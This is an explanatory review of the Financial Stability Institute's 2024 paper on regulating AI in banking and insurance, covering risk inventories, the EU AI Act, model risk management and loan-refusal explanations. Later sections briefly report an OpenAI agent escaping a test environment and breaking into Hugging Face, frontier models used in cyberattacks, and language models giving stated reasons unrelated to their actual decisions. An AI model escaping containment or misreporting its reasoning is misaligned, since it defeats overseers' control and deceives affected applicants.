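# "Regulating AI in the financial sector" (2024): the Financial Stability Institute's survey of how financial authorities govern AI

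## The paper and its findings on how banks and insurers use AI

Banks and insurers have used artificial intelligence (AI) for many years to score loan applicants, flag suspicious payments and answer customers' questions. Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, they have also had easy access to generative AI (gen AI), which produces text, images or other content in response to a prompt. In December 2024 the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) published *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, a survey of how financial authorities (central banks, supervisors and regulators) govern the use of AI. Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (2024) argue that existing financial rules already cover most of the risks. They also name six areas where authorities may need to clarify or revise those rules or write new ones.

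The FSI is part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel owned by central banks. Juan Carlos Crisanto, Jermy Prenio and Jeffery Yong of the BIS wrote the paper with Cris Benson Leuterio of the central bank of the Philippines. The paper, which is not binding on banks or supervisors, belongs to the FSI Insights series, in which FSI staff write about the practical side of financial regulation, often with people from supervisory agencies. The FSI's chair authorises each paper, but the views are the authors' own and may differ from those of the BIS or the Basel committees that set international standards.

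The paper updates a 2021 FSI paper by Prenio and Yong, looking in particular at newer guidance from Brazil, China, the EU, Qatar, Singapore, the UK and the US. Its account of how firms use AI draws on desk research and conversations with financial institutions. The authors criticize the existing literature for listing what regulators expect without explaining how to put it into practice. They therefore focus the practical part of the discussion on underwriting, which means deciding whether an applicant gets a loan or an insurance policy, and at what price. The paper concentrates on banks and insurers and leaves out the AI tools that authorities use in their own supervisory work.

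### What counts as AI

Financial regulators have no common definition of AI, but most lean towards the one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Under that definition, an AI system is a machine that works out from its input how to produce an output, such as a prediction, text, a recommendation or a decision, that can affect the physical or digital world. Systems differ in how independently they run and how much they change after release. The "model" is the component that works out how to produce the output, and the "system" is everything built around it.

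This definition is very broad. Logistic regression, the simple statistical formula behind many traditional credit scorecards, also turns an applicant's data into a prediction, and the wording alone gives no clear reason to exclude it. Crisanto and colleagues warn that broad definitions may cover "basic" statistical models like this, which the industry has used for decades. The definition in the EU's AI Act is close to the OECD's but not identical, and other jurisdictions use slightly different ones, most of them non-binding. A bank that operates in several countries may therefore struggle to tell which of its models count as AI.

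The paper describes data on AI use in finance as "anecdotal at best" and identifies competing definitions of AI as a significant obstacle to getting better data. These definitions make it hard to count AI uses across countries. If one bank reports its old scorecards as AI and another does not, their survey answers will differ even if they use the same technology. The paper suggests that public bodies and industry agree on a shared lexicon, starting with an aligned definition of AI, and adjust it as the technology changes.

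### What firms use it for

The paper describes AI use at one point in time, based on conversations and industry surveys. It sorts the uses by purpose. Some raise productivity, such as summarising documents, writing code or estimating the damage to a house after a claim. Others help with compliance and risk management, as when Citi used generative AI to read US rules on bank capital. A smaller number involve the core business of lending and insuring.

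Chatbots are common. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated that 37% of the US population had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. The simplest chatbots give information about a product, while the one at DBS, a bank in Singapore, can process a loan application and send the money to approved applicants immediately.

AI models used to detect fraud and money laundering flag money that moves quickly through several accounts, or payments that depart from the expected pattern. Older systems apply fixed rules, which criminals learn to evade and which raise many false alarms. HSBC estimates that its AI tool identifies two to four times as much suspicious activity as its previous system while raising 60% fewer alerts. If both figures describe the same payments, each alert identifies, on average, five to ten times as much suspicious activity as before (2 ÷ 0.4 to 4 ÷ 0.4). The estimate does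 not measure how much laundering goes undetected.

Many of the performance figures come from the firms themselves or from companies that sell AI to them. The paper takes HSBC's own estimate from a blog run by Google Cloud, a vendor. A 95% accuracy rate for the chatbot of the Brazilian bank Bradesco comes from an IBM case study. The claim that a chatbot can cut staff handling time by up to 30% comes from a Forrester report on an IBM product, and concerns a stylised bank. JPMorgan Chase told its investors it estimated that AI was worth around $1 billion to $1.5 billion to the bank in productivity and lower costs. These figures may well be right, but they probably come from projects that went well.

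Some insurers appear to be ahead of banks in using AI for underwriting. To set a premium, a marine insurer has to read reports from different sources on the vessel, the inventory and the shipping contract, and gen AI is good with large amounts of unstructured text. Banks have long scored borrowers, valued collateral and set interest rates using machine learning, in which a model learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

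In 2024, firms mostly kept gen AI away from customers and tried it on internal work first. Crisanto and colleagues list several reasons. A model might give wrong advice or sell someone an unsuitable product. Regulators expect firms to validate a model's results, which is difficult when the same question can produce different answers. It was unclear who would be responsible for a wrong result. Firms also doubted that customers would trust the technology, and worried about relying too much on outside model providers. Some banks banned gen AI until they had worked out safeguards, while others set up committees of senior managers to screen each proposed use.

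By June 2026, AI had gone "from experimentation to deep operational integration" across finance, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026). The note mentions customer service among the common uses but doesn't separate gen AI from older chatbots, so it is hard to tell how far the caution of 2024 has eased. Its assessment is qualitative, and the shortage of hard numbers was still a reason for new research in 2026. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, which examines adoption among financial firms and technology vendors, starts from the premise that the sector needs "more substantive, global evidence".

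### The risk inventory

Financial authorities usually sort risks by what they threaten. Prudential risks threaten a firm's soundness, conduct risks its customers, and financial stability risks the whole system. Crisanto and colleagues use the same three groups for AI and add a fourth for risks that fit none of them.

| Group | Risks listed | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Prudential | Credit, model, insurance, cyber, other operational, reputational, strategic and legal risk | An insurer charges too little because its model learned from data that predate a new disease |
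| Conduct | Unfair treatment of customers; price collusion | Firms' pricing software reacts to competitors' price changes until prices move as if by agreement |
| Financial stability | Herding; interconnectedness and concentration; opacity and complexity | Many firms rely on similar models and data, so they react to a shock in the same way |
| Other | Market competition, data privacy and environmental risk | A user manipulates a model into revealing personal data from its training set |

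Model risk, the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or misused, has one of the longest entries. A model can become less accurate when the data it receives stop resembling the data it was trained on. It can fit its training data so closely that it fails on new cases, or be too simple to capture the pattern. Staff may overestimate what a model can do and use it for tasks it can't handle. If nobody can explain how a model reaches its outputs, it is hard to judge whether its design is sound.

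### Whether any of these risks are new

The central claim of *Regulating AI in the financial sector* about this inventory is that none of the risks is new, but the paper puts this in three ways that do not quite agree. According to the conclusion, firms' use of AI may worsen existing risks but "currently does not appear to present new ones", with no exception for any kind of AI. The abstract includes an exception for gen AI, which may bring risks of hallucination (fluent output that is false) and anthropomorphism (users treating a model as if it could think or feel). A box on gen AI in the body of the paper takes a middle position, describing gen AI's risks as "mainly" an extension of existing model risk and anthropomorphism as "unique". The inventory lists hallucination under model risk.

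Some of this is probably loose drafting, but the answer also depends heavily on what one means by a risk. The inventory classifies risks by type of loss, so almost any technology's risks would fit the existing categories unless it caused a new type of loss. A hallucinated answer is a wrong model output, so it counts as model risk. A customer who follows bad advice because the chatbot seemed to care has suffered a conduct failure, and conduct rules long predate chatbots.

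A stricter test is whether the cause is new and whether the usual controls still work on it. By that test, gen AI does look different. Validation traditionally compares a model's outputs with known outcomes, which is easier when the same input always gives the same result, but gen AI systems include randomness by design. Anthropomorphism is even further from what a model validator checks, because the fault lies in the user's beliefs and the model's output may be accurate. The version in the abstract is therefore the most defensible of the three, and the unqualified statement in the conclusion is slightly too strong.

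### Cyber risk after 2024

The paper's discussion of cyber risk has dated faster than the rest. It mainly covers weaknesses that a firm takon by adopting AI, such as attackers corrupting the training data, breaking into the model, or copying it by sending it many queries. Crisanto and colleagues also discuss criminals' use of AI, which they expected to produce more convincing fake profiles and attacks that adapt as they go. They cite a 2024 survey in which most respondents thought gen AI would favour attackers over the following two years, but a footnote cites a UK government report from the same year that had not yet found substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cyber tasks.

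That finding held for about sixteen months after the paper came out. On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because of its cyber abilities. Adrian and colleagues write that in Anthropic's own tests, the model found thousands of severe, previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. One flaw was 27 years old. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, confirmed that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network without human help.

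Attackers did not have to wait for models of that class. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a later FSI paper that shares two authors with the 2024 one, describes how a single attacker breached nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 and took data relating to up to 195 million people. The attacker directed the operation but used two commercial products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for much of the technical work.

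Supervisors reacted within weeks of the Mythos announcement. In May 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury said jointly that the cyber capabilities of frontier models, the most advanced available, were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and at greater speed and lower cost. In July the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which oversees the EU's financial system as a whole, published *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). It acknowledged that data on real-world use were limited, but found that the available evidence consistently showed the models discovering large numbers of vulnerabilities, a significant share of them serious. According to A&O Shearman's *ESAs statement on mitigating ICT risks from frontier AI models* (2026), the EU's banking, insurance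 and securities authorities issued their own statement at the end of July, building on an ESRB warning and a letter from the European Central Bank to the large banks it supervises.

The most prominent warning came from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. On 31 August 2026 it published a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors from its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also Governor of the Bank of England. The FSB (2026) called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk "the most immediate concern". Bailey wrote that frontier AI may "materially" alter the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk", and so undermine confidence across the whole system (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). He asked governments to support the safe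 release of such models as a priority, and said financial firms should be able to rebuild critical systems from bare hardware after an attack. In October the FSB delivered its final sound practices for adopting AI. Basar (2026), in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*, reports that safe adoption will stay on the FSB's agenda in 2027.

The authors could reply that this does not refute the claim that AI brings no new risks, because cyber risk was already on their list and has simply grown. Adrian and colleagues also think the main danger is scale, and that new types of attack matter less. Crisanto, Currat and Yong call frontier models a "game changer" but still conclude that the foundations of cyber resilience have not changed, although firms must carry out the same practices faster and more intensively. The Mexican case fits this reading, since ordinary measures such as patching and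 changing passwords could have closed many of the security holes.

The reply works as a point about categories, but a large enough change in size can alter what a supervisor has to worry about. Crisanto, Currat and Yong report that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to spread from their first foothold to other machines, 65% faster than the year before. A bank whose staff need an hour to notice the intrusion has, in effect, lost that control. Many banks also run the same software, so a model that finds one flaw may give attackers access to all of them at once, turning what used to be one firm's problem into a problem for the financial system.

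The 2024 paper is also limited to the risks that arise when financial institutions use AI. A bank that had never bought an AI product would be just as exposed to an attacker using a frontier model, and perhaps more so, because it would lack the matching defences. Bailey also warned in August that borrowing to buy shares, high valuations and optimism about AI could together amplify a fall in the markets. The inventory does not cover such a correction, which could harm a bank even if it used no AI.

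## Applying existing financial rules to AI, and the EU AI Act

Most financial authorities have not written separate rules for AI, and Crisanto and colleagues think this is broadly right. They argue that a comprehensive AI rulebook for finance would mostly repeat existing law. Most of the AI guidance that governments and international bodies have published for all industries covers reliability, accountability, transparency, fairness, privacy and security. Banks and insurers must already follow rules on governance, risk management and consumer protection that deal with the same themes. Authorities can therefore concentrate on where AI makes those rules hard to apply.

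"Regulating AI in the financial sector" concludes cautiously that the need for separate and comprehensive rules "could be arguable", and that authorities may still want clarifications, revisions "or even new regulations" for uses that carry higher risks or greatly affect customers. It also cites an OECD survey of 49 jurisdictions in early 2024, in which most respondents had no plans for new rules on AI in finance, perhaps because existing rules already cover the risks. This is weak evidence that the rules are adequate, because an authority might also hold back if it lacks AI specialists or is waiting for its parliament to act.

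### Matching AI guidance to financial rules

Many national AI policies resemble each other partly because they draw on the OECD's AI Principles, a non-binding text published in 2019 and updated in 2024. The 2021 FSI paper found five common themes in the guidance it reviewed: reliability, accountability, transparency, fairness and ethics. By 2024, newer guidance put less weight on ethics as a separate subject and more on privacy, safety, security and explainability (the extent to which a human can understand how a model reached its output).

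| Theme | What AI guidance expects | Financial rules that cover it | Where AI makes them hard to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Independent testing and regular monitoring | Model risk management | Firms must also look for errors that harm customers |
| Accountability | Clear roles, good records, a board that answers for the results | Governance | It is unclear how much a human must be involved |
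| Transparency | Customers know when AI affects them and why it decided as it did | Consumer protection; model documentation | Complex models are hard to explain |
| Fairness | No discrimination, and a fair process | Fair treatment of customers; anti-discrimination law | Bias can arise without intent and is hard to measure |
| Privacy and security | Consent for using personal data; systems that withstand attacks | Privacy, cyber security and operational resilience | Attackers can corrupt training data |

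Existing financial rules and AI guidance overlap most on reliability. Banks have long tested their models independently and checked that they still work, and AI guidance requires much the same.

Existing rules on fairness fit AI less closely. A rule that lenders must treat customers fairly does not specify which statistical measure a model should satisfy, and the measures can conflict. Suppose 80% of the applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 60% in another. In both groups, a model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not. Its error rates for repayers and for defaulters are therefore the same in both groups, yet it approves 76% of the first group (0.9 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%) and only 62% of the second. Equalising the approval rates would make the error rates unequal, so two supervisors applying the same fairness rule to this model could reach opposite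 conclusions.

Guidance on generative AI increasingly covers copyright and energy use, which do not fit easily under financial rules on governance, risk management or consumer protection. This gap is probably small, since copyright law applies to banks too.

Crisanto and colleagues also acknowledge that the themes can conflict. A model with more inputs and parameters may predict more accurately but be harder to explain, which makes it harder to tell whether it is fair. Human intervention conflicts with efficiency, since a bank saves money by letting a model approve loans without anyone checking each decision. Privacy can also conflict with fairness, because a bank needs data on ethnicity to check whether its model disadvantages an ethnic group. Existing rules do not settle these trade-offs, so supervisors need a view on them whether or not they write new rules.

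### How jurisdictions differ

According to a Stanford University count cited in the paper, 32 of 128 countries passed at least one AI-related law between 2016 and 2023. Crisanto and colleagues divide the jurisdictions studied into two groups. Singapore, the UK and the US relied mostly on non-binding principles and voluntary commitments, supported by technical standards and general laws. They considered it too early to regulate such a fast-changing technology forcefully. Brazil, China, the EU and Qatar had passed AI legislation or were preparing it, because they wanted clear rules for firms and legal powers against unlawful uses.

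Both groups usually allow lighter treatment of less consequential uses. For example, a tool that summarises the minutes of internal meetings may fall outside the rules. A reinsurer, which sells cover to other insurers, may face less scrutiny of its AI than a company that insures the public.

Financial authorities do not always follow the approach of their own governments. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and its insurance counterpart EIOPA had issued only high-level principles, even though the EU chose legislation. Authorities in Singapore and Hong Kong also issued principles, while those in the UK clarified how their existing rules apply to AI. The global body for insurance supervisors reviewed its core principles and concluded they were broad enough to cover AI risks.

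Among the authorities that Crisanto and colleagues examined, only Qatar's central bank and several US state insurance regulators had issued regulations specifically on AI. These set detailed rules for firms that develop, buy or use AI systems, or that outsource work to a supplier that relies on them. The US states are a notable exception, since the US belongs to the group that prefers principles. But a footnote in the paper describes what the states issued as "regulations or guidance", so some of it may not be binding.

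### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to all industries and sorts AI by the harm it could do to people. It bans some uses, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are legal but come with strict duties. For limited-risk systems such as chatbots, the main requirement is that people know they are dealing with AI. Most other systems face few or no specific duties.

Two of the high-risk uses are in finance. One is assessing individuals' creditworthiness or setting their credit scores. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Models that score companies or price car insurance fall outside this list. The Act also makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud.

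Qatar's central bank instead defines a high-risk system as one that could seriously harm a firm's operations or the financial system. This is closer to the traditional concern of bank supervisors than the EU definition, which protects individual applicants. A trading model that could cause a bank to fail would count as high-risk in Qatar but is not on the EU's list. A small lender's credit-scoring model would be high-risk in the EU, though its failure would barely affect the financial system.

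The Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops an AI system, and a deployer, which uses it. Providers of high-risk systems have the heavier duties. They must manage risks, govern the data, write technical documentation, keep records, give deployers the information they need, and design the systems to be accurate, robust, secure against cyber attacks and open to human oversight. Deployers of these systems must follow the instructions for use, assign suitable people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs.

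### A bank that builds its own credit-scoring model

An EU bank that develops and uses its own model to score personal loan applicants is both a provider and a deployer under the EU AI Act, so it has both sets of duties. Slides hosted by the Bank of Finland describe the Act's requirements as "mostly covered" by existing financial legislation, but identify some as new for financial institutions. Under the Act, the bank's compliance with existing financial rules counts towards some of its duties but not others.

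| Duty | How far existing compliance counts |
|---|---|
| Quality management system | Following the rules on internal governance fulfils most of it |
| Monitoring the system in use | Following the rules on internal governance fulfils it |
| Technical documentation and logs | The bank can keep them with the records that financial law already requires |
| Risk management system | The bank can build it into its existing risk procedures |
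| Human oversight, data governance and cyber security | The Act gives no such credit, even where financial rules are extensive |
| Assessment of the effects on people's fundamental rights | This is a new task, which the bank must complete before first use |

The EBA compared the Act with banking and payments law in November 2025 and found no significant contradictions. The law firm Hogan Lovells cautions that a bank that complies with prudential rules does not automatically comply with the Act. The EBA noted that the Act does not count compliance with existing rules towards its requirements on human oversight, data governance and cyber security, although the EU's rules on bank capital and digital resilience already cover these areas extensively. The bank in this example will probably have much of the necessary evidence on file, but it must still check that evidence against the Act's requirements.

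The EBA's finding supports the FSI paper less than it may seem to, because two sets of rules can be consistent even though each requires things the other does not. The requirements differ here because prudential rules protect the bank from bad loans, while the Act also protects the applicant from a wrongful refusal. On a €10,000 loan, a bank might lose several thousand euros if the borrower defaults, but only a few hundred euros in profit if it turns away someone who would have repaid. A model that wrongly rejects many applicants may therefore look sound to the bank. Consumer protection law partly addresses this problem, but the Act's fundamental rights assessment requires the bank to consider applicants' interests before it uses the model.

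None of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply yet. On 24 July 2026, the EU published an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved the start date for credit assessment and the other stand-alone high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same new date. Until then, a bank that scores loan applicants in the EU will work mainly under existing financial, consumer and data protection law, much as Crisanto and colleagues suggest it could.

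### What EIOPA clarified

Crisanto and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the EBA and EIOPA "may follow suit" with their own AI rules to clarify the Act. In its 2025 exercise, the EBA compared laws. On 6 August 2025, EIOPA (2025) published an Opinion that explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law, rather than the Act, applies to AI. It covers data governance, record-keeping, fairness, cyber security, explainability and human oversight, but sets no new requirements. Crisanto and colleagues recommend this kind of targeted clarification.

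However, the Opinion excludes every system that the AI Act classes as high-risk, so that insurers do not face two overlapping sets of expectations. This made sense when the Act's duties were a year away, but they have since been postponed to December 2027. Until then, oddly, insurers have EIOPA's detailed guidance on how insurance law applies to AI that prices car insurance, but neither that guidance nor the Act's duties for AI that prices life insurance, which the EU considers more dangerous. General insurance law still covers both. EIOPA plans further guidance "where appropriate", and this gap would be an obvious subject for it.

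### Later work by the OECD and the FSB

The OECD's *Supervision of artificial intelligence in finance* partly agrees with the FSI paper. It finds that OECD members have appropriate regulations for AI in finance, but that supervisors may have difficulty interpreting and implementing them. If a supervisor cannot tell whether a lender has explained its model well enough, a new law that also requires an adequate explanation will not help much. Training, worked examples and more precise guidance would probably help more.

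The FSB also chose guidance over rules. In June 2026 it consulted on 12 sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI, and its final report in October also contained 12 (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). A&O Shearman's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* divides the proposals into four practices on organisation-wide governance, six on managing risk from development to use, and two on cyber, technology and supplier risks. The FSB's July presentation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes them as a reference, mainly for boards and senior managers, and not as an international standard.

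The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) urged the FSB to stay with principles that are proportionate and technology-neutral, meaning that firms must reach the same outcome whatever technology they use. It did not want authorities to turn the practices and case studies into prescriptive rules, and it welcomed the FSB's recognition that a firm can also create risks by not adopting AI. The GFMA lobbies for firms that would bear the cost of stricter rules, so it has an obvious interest in this position, but its argument is close to that of Crisanto and colleagues.

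According to Orrick (2026), the FSB acknowledged that it did not develop the practices to address the risks of frontier AI models, though some would help firms respond. The FSB's chair warned about these models in August. A bank could follow all 12 practices for its own AI and still be poorly prepared for an attacker who uses a frontier model.

CFi.CN's *FSB警告自主AI风险上升 金融机构须强化人类监督* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the FSB also changed its advice on autonomous AI (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement) between June and October. In the final version, the FSB calls for stricter human oversight of high-risk uses, with clear triggers for pausing a system until a human approves. It also dropped its suggestion that firms treat AI as a "synthetic employee" and now warns that AI reasons differently from people and may interpret its goals in unexpected ways.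 The news report mentions a July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

This change matters for the claim that existing rules are enough. Banks have long controlled staff by limiting what each person may approve, separating duties and supervising junior employees. If firms could have treated an AI agent as a member of staff, they could have reused all of these controls. But the controls partly rely on employees understanding what an instruction is for, and an agent may follow an instruction in a way that no employee would consider. Limits on what an agent can access or spend still make sense, but controls that depend on shared understanding are much less safe to reuse. In 2024, Crisanto and colleagues mentioned AI agents only in passing.

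### The case for binding rules

Jurisdictions that chose legislation wanted clarity and enforcement powers, and some thought it essential to protect consumers' rights. Non-binding AI principles give a rejected loan applicant no enforceable rights, but the EU's AI Act will give the applicant a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main factors in the decision.

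Regulators who prefer the existing approach can answer that financial rules are already binding, whether or not the accompanying AI principles are. In the US, for example, lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and in 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular on how this requirement applies to decisions by complex algorithms. Clarifying this existing rule gave applicants much of what the EU passed a new law to provide. Technology-neutral rules also avoid the problem of defining AI.

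The EU postponed its August 2026 deadline by 16 months just before it arrived, so banks that had prepared for it did not get the certainty that detailed legislation should provide. This gives regulators another argument for relying on guidance, which a supervisor can usually revise faster than the EU can amend a law. But that flexibility makes consumers' protections less secure, because an authority can withdraw a clarification more easily than a legislature can repeal a right.

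Vague rules can also hold back useful AI. Crisanto and colleagues cite work by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which reported that uncertainty about regulators' expectations made some banks cautious about adopting AI. They also suggest that firms may be waiting for greater clarity before investing billions. More specific rules could therefore benefit some of the firms that argue against them.

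The case for relying on existing rules is strongest where a bank loses money from its own mistakes. A bank that could misprice its loans has reason to test its model properly even when the guidance is general. The case is weaker for decisions about individuals, because an applicant whom a model wrongly refuses bears most of the loss and can rarely see how the model works. A specific, enforceable duty gives the bank a stronger reason to prevent such errors than its own interest does. Both of the financial uses on the EU's high-risk list involve decisions about individuals.

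## Governance, model risk and data in lending and insurance decisions

In the first four of its six recommendations, "Regulating AI in the financial sector" suggests that authorities may need to clarify who is responsible for an AI model at a bank or insurer, what expertise the firm should have, and how it should manage model risk and data. The paper discusses all four in the context of underwriting, where a model's mistake can lead a firm to wrongly refuse someone a loan or an insurance policy.

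### Who is responsible for a model

An underwriting model usually has an owner, developers and users. The owner has overall responsibility for its development and use. The developers build, test and document it, and the users are the credit officers or insurance underwriters who rely on its output. The board and senior management are ultimately accountable for everything the model does, even if the firm bought it from a supplier.

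A lender's model might refuse too many self-employed applicants because its developers trained it mostly on data from people with monthly salaries. Credit officers may not notice, since each refusal looks reasonable on its own. If nobody is assigned to check how the model treats groups that are rare in its training data, the error can last for years, even though the board is formally accountable. Crisanto and colleagues therefore want firms to allocate roles clearly across the model's whole life, from design to deployment.

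Accountability also requires directors to understand AI well enough to challenge decisions driven by it, and the firm's internal reviewers to understand it well enough to test those decisions independently. Crisanto and colleagues suggest that authorities state what expertise they expect before a firm expands AI in its core business. The expertise expected should depend on how the firm uses AI. For example, a firm would not have to hire data scientists who fully understand large language models (the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT) just to use one for low-risk tasks.

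### Human involvement in decisions

AI guidance describes human involvement in three main ways:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person intervenes in the decision itself, for example by confirming each refusal.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** people intervene when they design the model and when they review it later, but not in each decision.
- **Human-in-control:** people have the final say on critical decisions.

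Keeping a human in the loop is hard to reconcile with automated approval. If a lender receives 10,000 applications a day and a credit officer spends five minutes on each, the reviews would take more than 800 hours a day, the work of about 100 full-time staff. The lender could let the model approve loans and send only the refusals to a person. That would still save much of the staff time and protect the applicants who have the most to lose, but it would miss people whom the model approves for loans they can't afford. EU data protection law also limits full automation by giving people a right, with exceptions, not to face purely automated decisions that significantly affect them.

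By 2026, some regulators doubted that a human in the loop was the right safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB thought it more important to retain overall accountability. This makes practical sense, because a credit officer who has to confirm hundreds of decisions a day without seeing how the model reached them will probably agree with nearly all of them. The lender would then be paying for a review that offers little protection.

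To make oversight meaningful, an international assembly of data protection authorities wants overseers to have the expertise, resources and independence to evaluate decisions and intervene, according to *In data we trust?* (Crisanto, Currat and colleagues, 2026), a later FSI paper. Qatar's central bank requires that the overseer of a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The FSB's final sound practices similarly include triggers for pausing a system. A person who can stop a faulty model is probably more useful than one who signs off every loan.

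### What model risk management requires

Under model risk management (MRM), a firm documents, validates, monitors and limits its models. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a sequel to the 2024 paper, reviewed MRM guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Only a few national authorities had such guidelines, which tended to focus on models used to calculate regulatory capital, the minimum a bank must hold against losses. Many never mentioned explainability, but their requirements depend on it at almost every stage.

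| Stage | What the guidelines require | Why a complex model makes this hard |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Directors and senior managers understand the models well enough to challenge them | Nobody can follow thousands of interacting parameters |
| Development | Developers document the theory, assumptions, logic and limitations | They may know how they trained the model but not why it treats an applicant as it does |
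| Validation | Independent staff judge whether the design is sound | They can test the results but may be unable to trace the reasoning |
| Use and monitoring | Users question odd outputs, and the firm checks whether changed conditions affect the model | Some models update themselves, so it is unclear when the model has changed |
| Audit | Auditors check that the whole framework works | They depend on documents and tests with the same gaps |

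The guidelines also require more frequent and intensive checks for riskier models, and complexity raises a model's risk rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that explainability therefore matters most for models that are hard to explain.

If an authority's model risk management (MRM) rules already cover all models, Crisanto and colleagues suggest that it define the basic concepts and describe what makes a good explanation technique. If the rules cover only capital models, or if MRM requirements are scattered across general risk rules, they suggest that the authority consider new MRM rules for every type of model a firm uses.

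The two FSI papers define explainability and interpretability in opposite ways. The 2024 paper follows NIST, the US standards agency, in using explainability for how a system made a decision and interpretability for why. The 2025 sequel uses explainability for why a model produced an output and interpretability for how its inner workings led there, and it acknowledges the conflict with NIST in a footnote. A bank told to make its model "explainable" could reasonably ask which definition its supervisor is using.

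### Explaining a refused loan

Some models are simple enough to interpret directly. A decision tree, for example, is a series of if-then rules that a credit officer can follow, although people can apparently keep track of only about seven rules at once. For more complex models, firms can limit the complexity in advance or apply "post hoc" techniques, which analyse the model after training.

One post hoc technique is to build a surrogate, a simpler model that approximates the complex one for all applicants or for just one. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) builds a surrogate for one applicant by slightly altering the applicant's data, recording how the predictions change and fitting a simple model to the results. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a prediction among the applicant's characteristics, using a method that game theorists developed for sharing a payoff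 among players. A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to the applicant's data that would have led to a different decision.

A hypothetical lender rejects anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 15%. One applicant has high debt and a short credit history but is otherwise average.

| Applicant | Predicted chance of default |
|---|---|
| Average debt and credit history | 8% |
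| High debt only | 14% |
| Short credit history only | 10% |
| High debt and short credit history | 20% |

The lender refuses the loan because the prediction is 20%. SHAP divides the 12-point difference from the average applicant between the two factors by adding them in each possible order and averaging the results. High debt adds 6 points if it comes first (8% to 14%) and 10 points if it comes second (10% to 20%), an average of 8. The short credit history adds 2 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, an average of 4. The two averages sum to 12, and the applicant learns that debt mattered twice as much as credit history.

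Counterfactuals, however, show that bringing either factor alone to the average would be enough for approval. The applicant's predicted probability of default would be 10% with average debt and 14% with an average credit history, both under the cut-off. An applicant who saw only the SHAP values might struggle to pay off debt when waiting for a longer credit history would also have led to approval.

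Both explanations are correct, but SHAP divides up the prediction without using the cut-off. If the lender lowered the cut-off to 12%, only reducing the debt would help, yet the SHAP values would stay the same. Counterfactuals are therefore usually more useful to a refused applicant, while SHAP is more useful to a validator who wants to know what drives the model's predictions.

LIME's results for the same model and applicant depend on its settings. If it weights all four rows of the table equally, it attributes 8 points to debt and 4 to credit history, as SHAP does. If it gives nearly all the weight to the real applicant and the two versions with one factor corrected, the figures approach 10 and 6.

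Crisanto and colleagues cite a 2023 EBA survey of the explainability measures European financial institutions used. Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, were the most common (40% of respondents), followed by better reporting and documentation (28%), graphical tools (20%) and sensitivity analysis (8%), which tests how much the output changes when an input changes. The survey comes from a report on capital models, so it may not reflect lending in general, and it is too old to show what banks do now. A 2024 UK survey also found that SHAP and similar measures of each input's importance were the most widely used.

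### Limits of the techniques

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limits of explanation techniques:

- An explanation may not match what the model actually did.
- A small change in the data can produce a very different explanation.
- An explanation may not hold for a wider population.
- There is no generally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

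The last two are especially worrying when the lender chooses the technique. A lender that wants to avoid complaints could try several methods and report the most convenient result, and a supervisor would have no agreed standard for rejecting it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that authorities may need to require several methods together, because a single method may not fully explain a complex model and different people need different explanations. This would also make selective reporting harder. In the example above, a lender required to provide both SHAP values and counterfactuals could not hide that a longer credit history would have been enough.

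Large language models make the problem worse because they can write fluent reasons for their decisions. These reasons may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. If a lender asked one to assess an application and then copied its stated reasons into the refusal letter, the letter could be clear but explain the decision incorrectly.

### When a firm may use a model it cannot fully explain

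*Managing explanations* proposes that authorities adjust explainability requirements to the risk of each use. A model that sorts internal emails would need little explanation, while one that decides on loans would need much more. Developers who choose a complex model would have to justify it by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones under varied conditions.

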